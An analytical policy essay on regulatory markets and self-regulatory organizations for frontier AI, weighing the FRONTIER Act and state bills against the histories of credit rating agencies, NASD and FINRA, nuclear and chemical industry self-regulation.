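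Other states have moved more cautiously. An earlier version of Virginia's bill would have had a state agency license IVOs, but the law the governor signed in April only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in May that includes a voluntary pilot program, Fathom reports.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill is closer to Hadfield and Clark's compulsory market. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to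 alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Developers that broke the verification rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing assessors instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. Fathom also supports it but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. OpenAI has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it passed, states could not impose new verification requirements on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

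| Scheme | Must companies take part? | Who licenses the private bodies | What a company gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Government | Permission to operate | Proposal |
| Ball | No | A government commission | A shield from lawsuits over misuse | Proposal |
| Ohio HB 628 | No | Attorney general | A presumption against liability | Introduced |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency (designates them) | An audit it can cite in court | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
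| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the largest developers | Commerce Department | Compliance with the law | In committee as of September 2026 |

### Would companies choose the laxest regulator?

The main objection to all these schemes is that companies will pick the least demanding regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that all private regulators must meet outcomes set by the government, so they can compete only on cost and efficiency. That works only if a regulator that misses those outcomes is likely to lose its license.

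As a hypothetical example, suppose a strict regulator costs a developer $10 million a year in fees, testing and delays, and a lax one costs $4 million. If the developer's regulator loses its license, the developer loses $60 million while it finds another. The expected annual cost of choosing the lax regulator is then 4 + 60*p* million dollars, where *p* is the probability that it loses its license in a given year. This exceeds the strict regulator's $10 million only if *p* is above 10%.

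The calculation assumes that the strict regulator never loses its license. If it could also lose its license through bad luck, the lax regulator's risk would have to be more than 10 percentage points higher for the strict one to be cheaper. With a 5% risk for the strict regulator and 12% for the lax one, the expected costs are $13 million and $11.2 million, so the lax one is still cheaper.

A 10% annual chance of revocation is high, because a serious failure has to happen and the government has to trace it to the regulator and then revoke the license. If a lax regulator had a 10% chance of such a failure and the government revoked its license in half of those cases, *p* would be only 5%. The strict regulator would then be cheaper only if the developer stood to lose more than $120 million.

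Catastrophes are also too rare to reveal which regulators are lax. Suppose a good regulator would allow, on average, one disaster for every thousand years of a model's use, and each regulator oversees 20 models for ten years. A regulator three times as lax would still have about a 55% chance of seeing no disasters in that time. Car crashes are frequent enough for the government to compare regulators by results, but for catastrophic risks it would have to judge the regulators' tests and procedures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need its own technical expertise, which somewhat weakens the argument that private regulators could make up for the government's lack of it.

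Ball's rule that all of a regulator's clients lose their shield together does make a popular lax regulator a riskier choice. If each client had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a harm that led the regulator to lose its license, a regulator with ten clients would have a 9.6% chance of losing it each year, and an eleventh client would raise that above 10%. But there are only a few frontier developers. With five clients the chance is 4.9%, and revoking the license could remove protection from most of the industry at once, which a government might hesitate to do. Ohio's bill tries to address this by requiring the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license when a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was meant to prevent, though the attorney general could let the IVO fix the problem first.

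The threat is also weaker if clients have nowhere else to go. Illinois now requires audits of AI developers, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the profession needed to carry them out does not exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO within a year after the government licensed the first one with room for clients. If there were still only one or two IVOs by then, the government could hardly close one.

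### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known example of private gatekeepers competing for business from the companies they judge. A bank that created a mortgage security chose which agency would rate it and paid for the rating. The ratings had official force because regulators used them to decide, for example, how much capital banks needed to hold against a security. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. It also found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

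These figures do not isolate the effect of competition, since the agencies also badly misjudged house prices. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn examined competition more directly in a 2011 study of corporate bonds. They used the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose market share had grown more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This pattern fits the objection, although something else could explain part of it because Fitch did not enter industries at random.

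Defenders of regulatory markets can fairly reply that the rating agencies had no outcome targets and that the government did not audit their accuracy. A 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating their rating methods. Still, none of the three big agencies lost its federal recognition after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2015 the SEC suspended Standard & Poor's for a year, but only from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. Investors and regulators relied on the agencies too heavily for the government to shut one down, and the same could happen with a private regulator that certified most frontier models.

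### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers stronger evidence because it randomized the auditors' incentives. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

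Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

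The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The auditors also measured pollution against a fixed public limit, whereas private AI regulators would set many of the standards themselves and have more room to please a client.

California's law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for the yearly compliance audits it requires of large developers, and it forbids developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. Under these rules, an auditor can still worry about losing next year's contract, and the White House accord's company-hired auditors face the same pressure.

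Funding investigators independently would be expensive. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of AI credits to investigate a hack at the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. A pool funded by all developers could cover such costs without making investigators depend on the company they are investigating.

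Random assignment is harder to reconcile with a regulatory market, which is supposed to reward better methods by letting developers choose their regulator. As a compromise, developers could choose one regulator and the government could randomly assign a second to repeat some of the tests. Developers could still reward a regulator for being quick or cheap, but a lax one would be more likely to be caught.

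### What should the government reward?

The government could also pay private regulators according to how well they do their job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. Companies can develop AI safely or cut corners to win a race, and regulators can invest in good detection methods or save the money.

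In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch backfires once companies adapt to their regulator, behaving safely under a good one and unsafely under a weak one. The good regulator then catches no one and earns no bounties, even though it prevented the violations. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant" incentives, under which the government pays every regulator except those it finds to have missed unsafe behavior they should have detected.

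Suppose the government pays each regulator $10 million and good detection costs $3 million, which leaves a good regulator with $7 million. A weak regulator saves the $3 million but misses 80% of its client's violations. If the government discovers half of those misses and withholds the payment each time, the weak regulator can expect $6 million, less than the good one earns. If the government discovers only a quarter, the weak regulator can expect $8 million, which is more than the good one earns. With these invented figures, the government has to discover more than 37.5% of the misses to make good detection the more profitable choice.

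The model is theoretical and does not show how real companies or regulators would behave. Even the better incentives depend on a government that can find violations its licensed regulators missed. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does little to establish the federal office that would do this.

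## The case for a public regulator, and the record on capture and enforcement

Critics of a FINRA for AI want a government agency to make the important decisions itself. Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, allows an SRO a narrow role in *Financial Crises Teach Us* but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. He wrote the essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, whose *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his main claim that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. Wilkins (2026), the institute's president, accepts in *Fear Itself* that the safety risks are real and argues on democratic grounds that workers and civil society should have a say in how government handles them. An SRO would give no vote to the millions of people a dangerous model could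 harm.

The critics can also answer the argument about expertise by saying that if the government has to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to overrule an SRO, those people could regulate the developers directly. An agency that only reviews an SRO's work can manage with a smaller staff, but that staff still has to understand the work.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei calls for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favoritism.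 Either an agency or government-authorized private organizations could run the tests. The plan therefore differs from a self-regulatory organization mainly in that developers would have no seats on the body that stops a release.

David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for long lines. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei thinks Silicon Valley libertarians tend to believe all regulation slows technology down. The FAA is an awkward model for an AI regulator because, although it is public, it still depends on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, investigators for a House committee reported in 2020 that these employees had conflicts of interest and that the FAA had supervised Boeing poorly.

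In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want a new expert agency with a wider remit. They point out that AI depends on cloud computing and reaches people through search engines, browsers and app stores, markets that Congress never properly regulated. An SRO for frontier developers would have no authority over most of those markets.

### The NASD and the missing eighths

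The best-documented case of capture at an American SRO involves FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed its dealers. A dealer buys shares at one price, sells them at a slightly higher one and keeps the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8) for 70 of them. Quotes for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges used all eight.

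If the bid and ask both fall on even eighths, the spread is at least 25 cents, when it could be as low as 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them would pay an extra $125. Any dealer could have won business by quoting a better price, so Christie and Schultz suspected tacit collusion. Newspapers reported their findings in May 1994. Almost at once, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The sudden change makes it unlikely that dealers had avoided odd eighths because prices naturally cluster on round fractions, as some economists argued in their defense.

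In its own report, published in August 1996, the SEC found that dealers had followed a pricing convention, that some had harassed colleagues who broke it, and that the NASD had known about it for years without acting effectively. The NASD had also been lax about dealers who reported trades late or refused to honor their quotes. But at the dealers' urging, it had vigorously pursued firms whose day traders used Nasdaq's automated small-order system to profit from slow dealers.

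The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to spend $100 million over five years to improve enforcement. It also accepted 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). It moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against 24 dealers, and investors won settlements of about $1 billion. From 1997, new SEC rules made dealers display customers' orders that offered a better price, and spreads fell further.

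The reforms worked, but the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than fifty years before two professors found the pattern in price data.

FINRA now wants to undo one of the safeguards. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. Public governors would hold between 41.7% and 47.4% of the seats, not counting the chief executive's, and governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six. FINRA argues that the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which ended the conflict behind the scandal, and that professional staff now control enforcement. The sale did remove the conflict between running a market and policing it, but FINRA still depends on its members for money. The proposal would also allow industry majorities on the finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees.

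### FINRA's own record

FINRA does punish its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood a record $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year. In 2025 FINRA fined the company another $26 million, partly for weak controls against money laundering. Across the industry, FINRA's fines fell from about $174 million in 2016 to $57 million in 2020, and the number of firms it expelled fell from 24 to two. It is unclear from these totals whether brokers behaved better or FINRA looked less hard for violations.

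Brad Bennett, a former head of FINRA enforcement, thinks FINRA's fines are too low. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes him as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". Kahn also reports on FINRA's newer power to label high-risk firms "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

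Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 1.2 million financial advisers who worked between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. The researchers counted some settled customer complaints as misconduct, and a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid legal fees. Even so, past complaints predicted future ones, and FINRA had the power to bar many of these advisers.

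The data came from BrokerCheck, a database that FINRA, to its credit, makes public. But brokers could ask arbitrators in FINRA's forum to erase complaints from it, and a customer who had already settled had little reason to object. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob examined 6,660 such requests. Brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later, so the arbitrators were deleting information that investors needed. In 2023 the SEC approved stricter rules, which let state regulators take part and normally require three arbitrators to all agree to an erasure.

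FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given credible warnings about Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit between 2003 and 2005. Staff hesitated partly because they thought the offshore certificates might fall outside securities law. Examiners also overlooked warning signs at the firm of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, though he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to regulate.

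The SEC did no better than FINRA in the Madoff and Stanford frauds, which weakens the case for simply replacing an SRO with an agency. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years and never investigated them competently. SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme.

### An exchange and a bar association

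The New York Stock Exchange relied on specialists, floor traders who each managed trading in particular stocks. If one customer wanted to sell at $20.00 and another wanted to buy at $20.05, the specialist was supposed to match them. Some specialists instead bought from the first customer, sold to the second and kept the five cents. The SEC found that such improper trading had cost customers more than $158 million between 1999 and 2003 and that the exchange had failed to police it. In a 2005 settlement, the exchange agreed to set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulatory work. The SEC had proposed requiring every exchange and brokers' association to have a board with an independent majority, but it never adopted the rule.

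The State Bar of California answers to the state's supreme court, yet it failed for decades to stop Thomas Girardi, a lawyer famous for the pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. The bar received 205 complaints about him over some forty years, but he had no public record of discipline in December 2020, when a federal judge in Chicago froze his assets over money missing from settlements for the families of plane crash victims. The state supreme court disbarred him in 2022. Outside investigators hired by the bar reported in 2023 that Girardi had given gifts and other benefits to people at the bar, and that some officials with ties to him had handled complaints against him. A jury convicted him in 2024 of stealing millions of dollars from clients.

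### Just enough enforcement

An SRO can be lax without anyone taking gifts. Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty showed why in a 2005 model of an SRO that acts only to maximize its members' profits. Customers want strict enforcement because it protects them from fraud, but members prefer lax enforcement because it lets them keep more of the gains from trade, even when they compete with one another. If the government can also investigate, the SRO enforces just enough to keep it from stepping in, because members fear the government would be stricter than they would like.

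Suppose a broker gains 10 by cheating and pays a penalty of 50 if caught. Cheating stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 20%, because 20% of 50 is 10. Left alone, the SRO might catch 5% of cheats. If the SEC would take over enforcement whenever detection fell below 12%, the SRO would raise detection to 12%. The expected penalty would then be 6, so cheating would still be profitable. If the SEC's threshold were 20%, the SRO would match it, cheating would no longer be profitable, and the SEC would not have to investigate.

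In the model, the government steps in later when investigations are expensive, which lets the SRO be more lenient. Investigations would be very expensive for an agency without the staff to test a frontier model, so the quality of an AI SRO would depend heavily on the agency overseeing it. This supports the critics' demand for public expertise, but not necessarily their demand for direct public regulation. Real SROs also have motives that the model leaves out, such as professional pride and fear of scandal.

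### The complaint that SROs do too much

Libertarians and many brokers have the opposite complaint, that SROs use the power of government without its restraints. An article in the Washington Examiner called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and argued for abolishing them. Frazier, at the Cato Institute, objects in particular to letting one private body write standards, investigate violations and judge the cases. Courts have only partly sided with these critics. FINRA changed its rules after the 2024 ruling on expulsions, but in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

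FINRA has also faced pressure to treat firms more fairly during investigations. An outside review in 2026 recommended changes that could make enforcement more transparent and give firms more chances to defend themselves early, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

The NASD was lenient with the dealers who had influence over it and hard on the day-trading firms that cost those dealers money. An AI SRO could similarly demand tests that its largest members already run but a newcomer can barely afford. The Washington Examiner article proposes limiting such abuses by having any compulsory AI SRO expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it.

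### How AI developers differ from brokers

FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 firms with little disruption to the market, because customers can move to another broker. An AI SRO might have only five or six members. Suspending one could interrupt work at thousands of businesses and, if members paid equally, cost the SRO up to a fifth of its income. Having so few members would, however, let the SRO station examiners permanently inside each company, as bank regulators do at the largest banks. Those examiners would need full access to the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that outside evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements.

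It would also be harder to tell whether an AI SRO was doing its job. Christie and Schultz could expose the NASD because stock quotes were public and everyone agreed that wider spreads cost investors money. Frontier models have no comparable public data or agreed measure of harm. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", since models outgrow the benchmarks and a certificate may no longer hold after an update. Some findings would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker. An outside researcher therefore could not easily discover that an AI SRO had passed a dangerous model. The article recommends that industry not fund the writing of safety standards, though companies could fund shared testing equipment.

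Fines are also a weaker threat. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily fine, a single 60-day violation would cost a developer $60 million. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, the bill's threshold, takes in more than $800 million in that time. If it gained just a tenth of that by breaking a rule, the fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. Larger fines would help, but no payment can undo a catastrophe, whereas Nasdaq investors could recover their money years later. The power to stop a release therefore matters more than the power to punish, and few SROs have had to use a comparable power against their most important members.

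### Nuclear plants and chemical plants

Defenders of self-regulation reply that capture threatens every kind of regulator. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which presents Thomas's proposal, argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying and that an SRO would replace this with a public process. A public process would be an improvement, but the dealers captured the NASD partly through its formal committees. In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, William Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits SROs with helping American capital markets outperform Europe's, but his comparison leaves out too many other differences to prove much. He also expects AI companies that must write rules together to check one another's excesses.

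Nuclear power is the best evidence for that hope. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant, usually about every two years. The chief executives hear one another's results in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In 1988, after regulators had shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter about management, and the company's top executives soon left.

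Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the 1980s, but government rules also tightened, so the decline cannot be credited to INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, alone. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may share that fear. But most utilities then had local monopolies and could pass safety costs on to customers, which competing AI developers cannot easily do. INPO also works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

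The chemical industry tried self-regulation without such a threat. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. In its early years the program had no outside audits, and the association expelled no one for breaking the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using government data on toxic emissions. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program.

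King and Lenox concluded that an industry code without sanctions can attract companies that want the reputation without the effort. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have no agency above it, runs the same risk, as does the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan if it lasts too long. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs the safety nonprofit LawZero, told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily. According to Kahn, he also wants a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies meet them.
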